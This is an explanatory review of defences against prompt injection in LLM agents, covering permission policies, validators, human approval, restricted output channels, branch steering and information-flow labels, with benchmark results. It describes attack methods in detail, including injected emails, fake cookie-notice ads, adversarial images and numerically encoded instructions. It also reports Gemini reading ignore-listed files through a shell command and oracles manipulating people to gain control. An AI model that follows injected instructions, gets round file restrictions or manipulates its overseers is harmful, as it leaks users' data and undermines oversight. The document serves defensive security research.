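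Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, argues that external communication is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict. He welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out to personal accounts in June 2026. It limits the outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. A prompt injection in an uploaded file can still distort the answer. OpenAI's head of information security said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it reduces what ChatGPT can do.

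The Rule of Two limits which properties an agent can combine, but not how much of each it has. One of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent that can change production systems, satisfies the rule as long as filters keep untrustworthy data out of its context. It could still delete a database by mistake or in pursuit of its own aims. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and lists excessive privileges and agent mistakes among the risks the rule does not cover.

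### Permissions written for each task

The simplest approach is to fix an agent's permissions in advance. This suits an agent with one narrow job, but a general assistant needs different tools for different requests. For example, it needs the send tool to email an update to a colleague, but not to summarize unread emails, where an attacker could use the tool to send out the user's data.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) generates a new policy for each task. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool depending on the call's arguments. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives an error message with a suggestion to try a different tool or different arguments.

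In Progent's main example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent emails and send the summary to the user on Slack, so a language model proposes also allowing the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

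The weak point is that the model proposing these changes has also read the hostile email. To protect against this, Progent compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that P allows. The new policy takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent tests this with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If one exists, the update is an expansion and requires approval, even if it also removes other permissions. Between approvals, an agent's permissions can therefore only stay the same or shrink. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of updates were expansions.

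With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without reducing utility. On ASB, another benchmark, it cut the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. But Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion in these tests, to simulate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates depended on GPT-4o writing policies that mostly left out what the attackers needed. The first policy alone, without updates, cut AgentDojo's rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

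Alice's assistant would still be a difficult case because its job includes emailing strangers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. But Progent's rules can check arguments against a text pattern, so a developer could allow only replies made up of a weekday and a list of times.

### Who writes the policy

Someone or something has to translate an agent's task from an ordinary sentence into rules, but the sentence rarely contains enough information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of "do not share sensitive data", which a monitor cannot enforce until somebody defines which data are sensitive.

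A correct translation would permit the same actions as the user's request in every state the system could reach. Software can't check this directly because the request is ambiguous. According to the position paper, existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result.

Progent reduces part of this risk. The model that writes the first policy receives only the user's request and the list of tools, so a hostile email cannot influence it. The model may still misinterpret the request, and the solver cannot catch the mistake by comparing the first policy with an earlier one, because none exists. People can also write general rules that apply to every task, and no task policy can allow what those rules forbid.

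*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on people writing complete and correct policies, which they often fail to do. It also warns that updating these policies based on hostile tool results may loosen them. The solver's check makes any loosening visible, but somebody still has to reject it.

If a model with bad aims wrote the first policy, it could include permissions that served those aims. Having a different model write the policy might help, unless the two had similar faults. Progent's threat model does not cover this case, because it assumes that the attacker can change the data an agent reads but not the agent's model.

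### Separating reasoning from execution

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) assumes instead that the agent may already be compromised and makes no assumption about its safety training. In Parallax, the process that runs the model can only propose actions. A separate process validates each proposal and carries out those that pass. The agent cannot read or change the validator, whose configuration is part of the compiled program. Before a destructive action, the system saves the current state so that it can undo the damage.

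The validator starts with fixed rules, which handle most proposals. Cases that need more judgement go to a classifier or, within a limited budget, to a language model. This lets Parallax consider context that a simple rule would miss, but some verdicts then depend on a model that an attacker might fool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to language models as monitors for this reason.

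Fokou evaluated the design by skipping the agent's model and sending harmful tool calls straight to the validator. This avoids a problem with ordinary prompt injection tests, which can make a weak boundary look strong if the model happens to ignore the injection. Across 280 attacks in nine categories, the default configuration blocked 98.9 percent with no false positives, and the strictest configuration blocked them all. These results are encouraging, but the set of attacks was fixed, and a capable agent could study each refusal and try something else.

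### Which layer stopped the attacks

Jing's main experiment, from September 2026, helps show how much each layer contributes. The system has a planner that drafts actions, a gate that applies the policy, an executor that runs approved actions and an auditor that reviews the log. Jing calls this division of roles separation of duties, after the accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. When the gate approves a script, the approval covers only that script's exact bytes and works only once.

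The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised ones, 31 attacks on the approval process and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. The main attack success rate uses the disguised operations, except for five that could not run on any version of the system. Jing compared eight variants, of which these five show the progression best:

| Variant | Successful attacks out of 117 | Attack success | Ordinary tasks refused |
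|---|---|---|---|
| Commands run directly | 115 | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command text | 51 | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 36 | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture with a final check of file contents | 36 | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The simple gate stopped 64 attacks, and the rest of the architecture stopped another 15. The last two variants differ only in the sandbox, which blocked 27 of the remaining 36 attacks. Without the sandbox, almost a third of the disguised commands got through, so separation of duties accounts for only part of the fall from 98.3 to 7.7 percent. But Jing added the sandbox last, so the table doesn't show how many of the other attacks it would have stopped without the gate.

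The sandbox works well here because the operating system has to work out the real location before it writes anything. Windows accepts many names for the same location, so a gate that looks for the usual one will miss a command that uses an old-style short file name, a link or an environment variable. Willison describes a similar failure in Google's coding tool Antigravity. Its file-reading tools would not open files on a project's ignore list, so Gemini printed the contents with a shell command.

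The final check of file contents protects against an agent that gets approval for a harmless script and then changes it before it runs, so it made no difference to disguised commands. With the check, the system blocked 90.3 percent of attacks on the approval process, up from 61.3 percent without it.

The 7.7 percent figure is less reliable than the others because Jing calculated it from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, five (7.6 percent) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, since the model predicted that five of the 94 commands would succeed, but five different ones did. One of these deleted a file on another disk volume, which the sandbox should have prevented. In a separate comparison, 45 of 88 commands changed from refused to executed when Jing switched off the sandbox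 and its approval step.

The sandbox also blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks. For example, the gate allowed work in a temporary folder but the sandbox did not, so aligning the two policies might let some of these tasks run. All the tests ran on a single Windows computer. Jing treats the agent as a possible adversary but, like Fokou, tested only attacks written in advance.

### Human approval

An approval is permission that a person grants for one action. It can cover cases that nobody foresaw when writing the policy, but it takes time and attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the coding agent originally asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command. Some developers avoided the interruptions by turning off the checks.

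Users who keep permission prompts on may stop reading them. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Auto mode, in which AI safeguards judge each action before it runs, caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

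The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. An outside company made 720 prompt injection attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation and suggests trying a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary setup step.

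Another approach is to plan the work so that fewer actions need approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, published in February, argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to secure agents. Researchers scored these agents on tasks they finished without human help, but compared them with unprotected agents that would need frequent approvals in real use. Their fairer measure is

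TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k human interventions / all tasks

TCR@0 is therefore the share completed with no human help. They also count the total number of interventions across all successful tasks.

The agent Prudentia builds on Fides. Its planner takes into account which actions the policy will block and can look for another route. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which the system then treats as trusted. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each of which needs a tool that untrusted text may not trigger. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. Endorsement also lets the agent complete a to-do list that an isolated planner could not have planned for.

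With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of AgentDojo's tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1 percent for Fides and 24.3 percent for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia averaged 19.2 interventions across the whole benchmark, compared with 36.8 for Fides, but completed 73.2 percent of tasks to Fides's 75.7 percent.

Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person will recognise and stop a malicious action. Anthropic's experiment suggests this is optimistic, though people might pay more attention if they saw fewer prompts. Endorsement also makes each mistake more serious. If Alice endorses an email without noticing the attacker's line, the assistant will trust that line too and stop asking her before each action that depends on it.

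## Restricted output roles

When Alice endorses a stranger's email, its whole text enters the planner's context. To arrange a meeting, the planner needs only two facts, whether the stranger wants to meet and when. With a restricted output role, the quarantined model can pass on those facts in a fixed form while the rest of the email stays in its own thread.

### Four permitted types

Costa and colleagues suggested, in a side note to their work on Fides, that a quarantined model could give the planner a yes or no, or an item from a fixed list. Jacob and colleagues develop this idea into a general design called type-directed privilege separation. The designer writes a form, called a handoff, in which each field can be a whole number, a decimal number, yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. The quarantined model reads the hostile text and fills in the form, and the planner reads only the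 form. The quarantined model can still pass free text in a variable that the planner cannot open, as in Willison's design. If the form has no fields, the design is the same as Willison's.

The system enforces the form with structured output, a feature that most model providers offer. Typically, the provider's software checks candidate tokens as the model writes and rules out any that would break the form. An injected instruction may cause the quarantined model to try to write a sentence in the "weekday" field, but the software will accept only a weekday. The trusted computing base therefore includes this software but not the quarantined model.

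### Three case studies

Jacob and colleagues built three agents for tasks in which the planner has to make decisions based on untrusted text.

The first agent shops on WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. In one request, the user wants a shelf-stable bundle of crackers, spicy beef and cheese. The researchers had GPT-4o write customer reviews, then added an injection to one review of the right product, giving a false warning meant to drive the agent away. In the protected version, the quarantined model reads each review and scores it from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The agent bases its decision on the median of each score, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page.

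The median also adds some protection. If five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, an attacker who turns one of the 9s into a 0 leaves the median at 8. But the planner still reads the product description directly, so this version protects against hostile reviewers but not a hostile seller.

The second agent arranges meetings by email, much like Alice's agent. Each simulated calendar has 63 one-hour slots, nine a day for seven days. The quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of suggested slots. It puts the meeting's description and location into a variable, which the planner copies into the calendar without reading it. A separate model drafts the replies and never sees the quarantined model's context. In the attack, the other person asks for the whole week's calendar, including the private details of every event.

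The planner can read the calendar, so a hostile meeting description could reach it during a later request unless the software hides that field.

The third agent fixes bugs in open-source software, working from 180 real bug reports in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The attack adds a request to create an unrelated file. This handoff is much more elaborate than the others. The quarantined model picks one of 52 categories of bug, estimates how large the fix will be and lists suspicious regions of code by file number, line numbers and likely role. Another model uses the handoff and a clean copy of the code to write three plans for the fix. A quarantined judge reads the bug report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The agent that finally edits the code sees the handoff and the chosen plan, but not the report.

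| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros are expected, because the design gives the attacker's sentence no route to the planner. The tests alone would be weak evidence, because each agent faced a single fixed injection. The small gains in utility, three more shopping requests out of 500 and one more meeting out of 100, are probably due to chance. The unprotected shopping agent also failed almost four fifths of its requests, so a stronger agent might have lost some utility that this test could not detect.

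The bug-fixing agent fixed 42 fewer bugs out of 180. Bug reports are harder to reduce to a form than product reviews, where two scores capture most of what a shopper needs, or meeting slots, which are already items on a list. If a user complains that a function returns the first day of the month when it should return the last, the handoff can identify the file, the lines and the category "missing or incorrect return value", but it has no field for the correct day. Jacob and colleagues also attribute the loss to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports.

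The paper argues that 45 percent is still useful, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48 percent without protection. But that model was already old at the time of the tests, and anyone using GPT-5.2 would care more that the protection removed a third of its successes. Arriving at this form also took considerable testing on a separate set of bugs, though the paper suggests that future work could automate the process.

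### Summaries in free text

An obvious way to recover the lost information is to let the quarantined model write a short summary for the planner. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) include this defence in *ORBIT*, a framework for testing multi-agent systems. They call it "dual-LLM", although Willison's pattern forbids free text from returning to the planner. In their version, a quarantined model summarises every tool result and the planner reads the summary.

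The quarantined model's prompt instructs it to describe any instructions in the content neutrally instead of following them, and to copy only plain facts such as filenames and numbers. No software checks that it complies. An attacker who takes over the quarantined model can therefore choose the words the planner reads.

The experiments covered four kinds of attack, each on the model that had proved most vulnerable to it:

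| Threat | Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, free-text summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coding agent secretly adds a security hole | GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 48.0% |
| Two coding agents each add half of a security hole | GPT-5.4 | 30.0% | 24.0% |
| User asks a browser agent to do harm | Qwen3-235B | 36.0% | 9.0% |
| User asks for malware | GPT-4o | 11.2% | 8.8% |

Hagag and colleagues mark only the browser result as significant. The first result may also be real, since a difference as large as 36 successes in 50 against 24 in 50 is unlikely to arise by chance. Even so, a separate language model that scored each action before it ran cut that attack's success rate to 12 percent.

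Prompt injection was not among these threats. The harmful instruction came from the user or was already in the agent's prompt, so it did not have to pass through the quarantined model. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well summaries would stop an injected instruction. With malware requests, the summaries preserved the meaning of the code, and there was no injected instruction for them to remove. In the browser tests, the agents refused 82 percent of requests at the planning stage, up from 14 percent, possibly because the quarantined model is prompted to flag anything suspicious. All the attacks used fixed templates, which Hagag and colleagues say probably makes the defences look better than they are.

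With no attack present, summaries also reduced the share of issues the coding agents resolved by 9.2 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.5 percent. None of the other defences caused a detectable drop on this test. The loss is smaller than the 23.3 points in Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing study, but the two are not directly comparable. Jacob and colleagues restrict only the bug report and let the agent read the code itself, whereas Hagag and colleagues summarise the output of every tool.

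### How much can get through

The difference between a form and a summary can be put in numbers. If a part of the system can give N different answers, one answer carries at most

b = log₂ N bits

Each additional bit doubles the number of possible answers. The figures below are upper limits, which an attacker reaches only by controlling the answer completely.

| Permitted output | Possible answers | Capacity |
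|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 63 meeting slots | 63 | 6.0 bits |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 11 × 11 = 121 | 6.9 bits |
| A list of up to three meeting slots | 254,080 | 18.0 bits |
| 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000²⁰⁰ | 3,322 bits |

A 200-token summary can thus carry nearly 500 times as much information as a pair of review scores. The bug-fixing handoff falls between the two. If the project has 4,000 files of 1,000 lines each and the quarantined model lists ten regions, each region carries about 35 bits and the whole handoff about 356, enough for a 70-letter sentence at five bits a letter. Of the three agents, the bug-fixing agent has by far the largest handoff capacity, yet it lost the most utility because most of those bits can describe only where a bug is.

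Capacity also adds up across answers, so a part that answers r times has a total capacity of r × b bits. A four-digit password needs 13.3 bits, so the scores for two reviews could carry one. This is a good reason to keep secrets out of the quarantined model's context, even when the model can only answer with numbers.

When Foerster and colleagues adapted Fides to computer use, they let its planner read yes-or-no answers about the screen, because otherwise it could not choose between branches. But enough answers about the same hidden variable will reveal everything in it. For example, fourteen well-chosen questions can identify any four-digit code. The researchers therefore limited each run to 70 function calls and allowed the planner to use any one variable at most five times.

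### Numbers that encode text

Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot contain an injected command because a command requires free text. This is too strong, since computers store all text as numbers. An integer of up to 1,000 digits could specify any of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 200-token texts from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Their general definition of the integer type allows integers of this size because it sets no upper limit.

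A long list of small integers has the same problem, because each number could stand for a letter. Jacob and colleagues call this risk a decoding attack and limit lists to "some small upper bound" that they do not specify.

An instruction encoded as a number would work only if the planner decoded it and then followed it. A planner expecting a line number has no obvious reason to do either. But language models can read many common encodings, and the case studies tested only plain English injections, so they don't show whether encoded ones would work. Giving every number a range is safer. A line number never needs to exceed the length of the file, so software can reject any that does.

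Fixed lists are safe only if someone trustworthy wrote the items. Suppose Alice's assistant must find the email about an invoice, and its developer builds the list of permitted answers from the subject lines in her inbox. Each answer is on the list, as the rule requires, but a stranger may have written it. If an attacker sends an email with an instruction as its subject and the quarantined model selects that email, the planner receives the instruction. The developer could avoid this by numbering the emails and giving the planner only the number.

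Jacob and colleagues require designers to vet each item in advance. Their bug-fixing agent departs slightly from this rule, because its quarantined model returns a file number that the software replaces with the file's path before the planner reads it. Anyone who can name a file in the project can therefore write a little of the planner's input. This hardly matters here, because the agent already has to trust the project's code, which it reads directly.

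### Small answers with large effects

Researchers considered limiting an AI's answers before language models could use tools. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) discussed oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. They worried that a highly intelligent oracle would use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. They proposed two designs: a low-bandwidth oracle, which can transmit only a limited amount of information, and a counterfactual oracle, which chooses its answer as if it expected nobody to read it.

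An oracle of this kind might mislead people to further its own aims, whereas Jacob and colleagues' quarantined model misleads the planner because of something it has read. The limit on capacity is the same in both cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke argued that their designs would not manipulate users into releasing them, even under pessimistic assumptions. Three years later, *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020), which Armstrong co-wrote, described oracles as "only moderately promising" and likely to work for a short time at best.

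Even a short answer can change what happens next. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that an oracle's advice may alter the outcome it is meant to predict. If an oracle's one-bit answer is that a bank will fail, people who believe it may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

For an agent, the harm from a false answer depends on what the planner does with it. Suppose a shopping agent asks the quarantined model whether a laptop matches the user's request, and buys it if the answer is yes. If that one-bit answer is a false yes, the agent spends the user's money on the wrong laptop. A false summary of 3,000 bits might do no harm if the system only displays it to a user who knows better.

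A small capacity does limit the number of outcomes an attacker can choose among, to at most 2ᵇ for b bits. For a given product, a developer could run the planner on all 121 pairs of review scores and see what it does with each. With meeting slots, the worst of the 63 answers might be a meeting at six in the morning, if the designer had allowed one. Nobody could check every possible summary this way. But the check is useful only if someone looks at the consequences of a false answer. For the laptop, it would show that "yes" needs another safeguard, such as a spending limit or Alice's approval.

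### Branch steering

The zeros in Jacob and colleagues' results do not cover attacks that use false information. Foerster and colleagues study such attacks in computer use, where they are especially hard to avoid. In what they call branch steering, an attacker makes a quarantined model give a permitted but false answer, which sends the plan down a branch that suits the attacker.

CaMeL-NOVA's plans often include a step that looks for a cookie notice and clicks the button to close it. An attacker can buy an advertisement that resembles a cookie notice. The vision model then returns the advertisement's position, the agent clicks there and the browser opens the attacker's site. This attack works even though the planner wrote every step that ran and the vision model returned only a pair of coordinates. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a pair of coordinates carries about 21 bits, which is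 enough to select any button on the screen.

The attacker has to guess what the plan will contain, and routine steps are the easiest to guess. The planner's prompt includes standard advice on things like cookie notices, which makes CaMeL-NOVA's plans more useful but also more predictable.

In an ordinary CaMeL agent, a policy can check the recipient of an email before the send tool runs. The coordinates of a click don't show what it will do, because the same click could close a notice, delete a file or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out CaMeL's policies and tested two redundancy checks instead.

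In the first check, another model compares the proposed click with the DOM, the browser's structured description of the page's elements. In the second, a model from a different company examines the screenshot and the vision model's answer. If either check raises an alarm, the system stops and gives the user a record of the run.

The DOM check flagged 6 of 10 runs with a simple fake notice. The combined check flagged 5 of 10 runs with a more elaborate fake that also changed the page's description of itself. Because the attacks differed, these figures cannot be used to rank the checks. On 17 harmless tasks, with up to five attempts at each, the DOM check raised false alarms on 4 and the combined check on 3. Nearly all of these came from genuine cookie notices that a checker misclassified as fake. With either check, 3 of the 8 browser tasks set off a false alarm, a high rate for checks that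 missed about half the attacks.

The combined check also more than tripled the number of tokens CaMeL-NOVA used and raised the cost of the 17 tasks from $5.40 to $18.37.

In a second attack, the researchers altered the pixels of a banner on drugs.com. The user wanted the natural products database, but the vision model chose a link to a particular drug and explained that the drug was a natural product. The attack got past both checks. An image designed to fool one model often fails to fool another, and the checks rely on this. But here the page looked normal and the answer came with a plausible reason, so the attacker didn't need to fool the checkers in the same way. The researchers demonstrated the attack once, against UI-TARS, whose weights are public. Such an image would be harder to prepare for a model whose weights are secret.

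Narrower questions helped against the simple fake notice. Some plans asked only for elements that the page listed as buttons. A basic advertisement cannot create one, so the attack failed against those plans. This restriction adds little overhead and does not depend on another model's judgement, but it would not stop an attacker who could add real buttons to the page.

Branch steering becomes harder as the attacker's goal becomes more specific. One false answer is enough to send the agent to another site or make its task fail. To redirect a payment, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a payment, a user who is logged in at the right moment and at least two false answers that fit together, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that reads something and later sends something. Foerster and colleagues consider such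 plans uncommon, but an email assistant routinely follows them. If Alice's assistant sends only her free hours for the chosen weekday, a false answer can make it send the wrong day's hours. If it sends whatever text the quarantined model extracts from her mailbox, a false answer could include the reset code.

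## Logged and labelled channels

If Alice's assistant emails the reset code to a stranger, a log of its outgoing mail will record what it sent and when, but she may not find the entry until after the attacker has changed her password. Besides logging messages, a channel between two parts of a system can carry labels that identify where the data came from. It can also block messages that break a policy, which is the only one of these three measures that would have kept the code private.

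### Recording, labelling and refusing

Recording is still useful after a leak, because Alice might be able to cancel the code before the attacker uses it, and the designer could trace the leak to a gap in the policy. Labels make the tracing easier by showing that a stranger's email was in the context when the assistant wrote its message. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes records that connect a value's source, the steps that changed it and the action that used it. A policy can then depend on where a value came from as well as what it contains. But if no software checks the labels before the send tool runs, they only make the log more informative.

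A log can also help the monitor decide what to refuse. Suppose the assistant may delete a folder only after backing it up. A label on the folder's contents would not be enough to enforce this rule, because the rule depends on what has already happened. *APPA* (2026) therefore keeps both labels, which describe data, and an event log, which records what the agents have done. A tool can require that a certain event has or hasn't occurred.

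### How labels combine

Costa and colleagues, who built Fides, give each piece of data a label with two parts. The trust part is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The secrecy part can be a simple "public" or "secret", but for email it is more useful as a list R of the people who may read the data. When a program or model combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (the less trusted of t₁ and t₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

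The symbol ⊔ is called a join. The result is untrusted if either input is untrusted, and people may read it only if they may read both inputs. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Software can track each value separately through an ordinary program, but not through a language model. The safe assumption is therefore that everything in the context influenced the output, so the output's label is the join of all the labels in the context. As the model reads more, this label can only stay the same or become more restrictive.

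The monitor then makes two checks before a call that sends information:

- The context that produced the call must be trusted.
- Every recipient must be in R.

Costa and colleagues point out that the second check alone does not prevent prompt injection. An attacker could still choose which tool the agent calls, but could not make the agent send information to someone who is not allowed to read it.

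### The meeting request, label by label

Suppose Alice's assistant runs as a single thread and still has the reset code in its context from an earlier task. As before, anyone may see her free hours.

| What enters the context | Its own label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's instructions | trusted; anyone | trusted; anyone |
| The reset code | trusted; Alice | trusted; Alice |
| The stranger's email | untrusted; Alice and the stranger | untrusted; Alice |
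| Alice's free hours | trusted; anyone | untrusted; Alice |

The model now calls the send tool with the stranger as the recipient. The call fails the first check because the context is untrusted, and it fails the second because the stranger is not on the list of readers. The monitor refuses the call, so the reset code stays private.

The monitor would refuse the same call even if the message contained only free hours, because the model wrote the message after reading the code and the monitor can't verify that the code didn't influence it. In a new thread without the code, the context label would be "untrusted; Alice and the stranger", and the call would pass the second check. It would still fail the first, because the assistant has read the stranger's email. An honest meeting request from a stranger would fail for the same reason.

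Security researchers call this gradual tightening label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to vary how many agents a system has, what kinds they are and how they connect. They found that some designs lost less utility than others, but that design alone could not fully prevent the loss. They conclude that systems also need declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a label.

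Endorsement is the equivalent for trust, and Prudentia's users endorse an email manually by approving it. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might also mark a document as trusted after a prompt injection detector has passed it, though the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the detector. They also describe a method from earlier work that finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those messages alone. The new response can have a less restrictive label because the model has processed fewer messages.

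### Hiding and revealing data in Fides

Fides mostly avoids label creep by keeping restrictive data out of the planner's context. Before showing the planner a tool result, it compares each field's label with the context's label. If a field would make the context more restricted, Fides hides it in a variable. The other fields stay visible, whereas Willison's controller hides the whole result.

With a suitable policy, Fides could handle Alice's meeting like this:

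1. The planner requests the latest email. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so Fides treats the address as trusted and leaves it visible. It puts the subject and body into variables.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model which weekday the email proposes. The answer must be a weekday or "none", and it goes into another variable.
3. The planner opens that variable and reads "Thursday". The context is now untrusted, but its label also records that the untrusted data is only one item from a short list.
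4. The planner requests Alice's free hours on Thursday.
5. The planner calls the send tool with the stranger's address and the free hours. Alice's policy allows a short-list answer to influence this call, and the stranger may read everything in the message, so the monitor lets it through.

The reset code would be in a variable that only Alice may read. If the planner tried to add it to the message, the second check would fail. Step 5 works only if whoever wrote the policy decided that a weekday is safe enough to act on.

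Fides controls direct flows of data, but people can also learn information from an agent's choice of actions. If the assistant replies only when Alice has a free hour, the stranger can infer from its silence that she is busy. A refused call can reveal information similarly. Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because a rule that prevented it would forbid almost any outward action after the agent had read something secret.

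### Fides on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024 that newer ones have since overtaken. With GPT-4o and the policies turned on, Fides stopped every attack in the test. AgentDojo's checker counted three successful attacks, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and judged that none had succeeded. The checker sometimes counted calls that the policy had already blocked, or harmless Slack messages that the policy allowed.

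They compared Fides with an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy checks. The figures below are the shares of tasks that each agent completed with GPT-4o and no attack present:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| Fides with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

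Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on average, and about 16 more with o1. The ordinary agent did better on travel tasks. The policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context, so they did not lower its score, while GPT-4o often mishandled Fides's variables. With o1, Fides's travel score rose to 68 percent.

Costa and colleagues also turned the policies off to measure how hiding and revealing data affected task completion by itself. With o1, Fides completed 6.3 percent fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. With GPT-4o the gap was 23.7 points, so most of that gap came from the older model's trouble with the extra steps.

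The labels in these tests were unusually convenient because a field counted as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave a clear baseline, but a designer in the real world doesn't know where attacks will appear and would probably have to distrust more fields, with some loss of utility. The tests also left out restricted answers, such as the weekday in step 2, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

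Labels do not ensure that an agent makes good decisions. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides had hidden the transaction's description from the planner, which received only trusted fields such as the amount and date. The planner treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without checking the description. The monitor allowed this because no untrusted data had reached the planner.

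### Labels that persist between sessions

An assistant that stores data from earlier work also has to store the data's labels. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a company, Acme, and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. The attacker needs no hidden instruction, because the user wants to make a payment. If the agent stored the account number without its label, nothing would show on Tuesday that the number came from an untrusted document.

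SPA, published in August 2026, stores each result with its label and a short description. Suppose an account number stored on Monday is needed for a payment on Tuesday. The planner reads the description but not the number, and writes a plan that retrieves the number and passes it to the payment tool. Retrieving the number also restores its label from Monday. Before any step runs, ordinary software checks the labels throughout the plan and rejects the whole plan if it breaks a policy. The planner gets no second try, so it cannot keep revising an unsafe plan until one version passes.

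The checker also labels decisions. In the program for Alice's meeting, the assistant sends an email only if "wants_meeting" is true, and that value comes from the stranger's email. SPA therefore treats every step inside the "if" as untrusted. If the send tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the plan, even though the stranger's email influences the decision only through a yes or no. Fides could accept the same yes-or-no answer under a more lenient policy.

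Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each of the 97 tasks into a series of two to five requests. They used gpt-5.4-nano, a small model. The results below are for the version of SPA that can see the installed tools when it plans:

| | AgentDojo | Version with several requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without label checks | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed with label checks | 29.0% | 35.3% |
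| Attack success without label checks | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Attack success with label checks | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Most of the protection evidently came from planning before the agent read any untrusted text. On the original AgentDojo, the label checks stopped only four more attacks out of 949, all against the same banking task. They cut the number of completed tasks by almost half, mainly by rejecting plans that passed untrusted data to sensitive tools. The remaining 0.2 percent of attacks recorded as successful on the second benchmark may not have succeeded. That figure would equal two attacks if the benchmark also had 949 attack runs, and Girrens and Wang report two cases that AgentDojo counted as successes although SPA had rejected the plan.

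We can infer little from these results about Monday's invoice. Attacks succeeded in only 0.6 percent of runs even when the researchers let later planners read the stored values, but they acknowledge that AgentDojo's attack only weakly tests delayed poisoning. A better test would be to store a false account number in one session and check who receives the money in the next session.

Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some utility by endorsing data after an explicit check. For example, the system could trust an account number after checking that it matches the one the company has on file.

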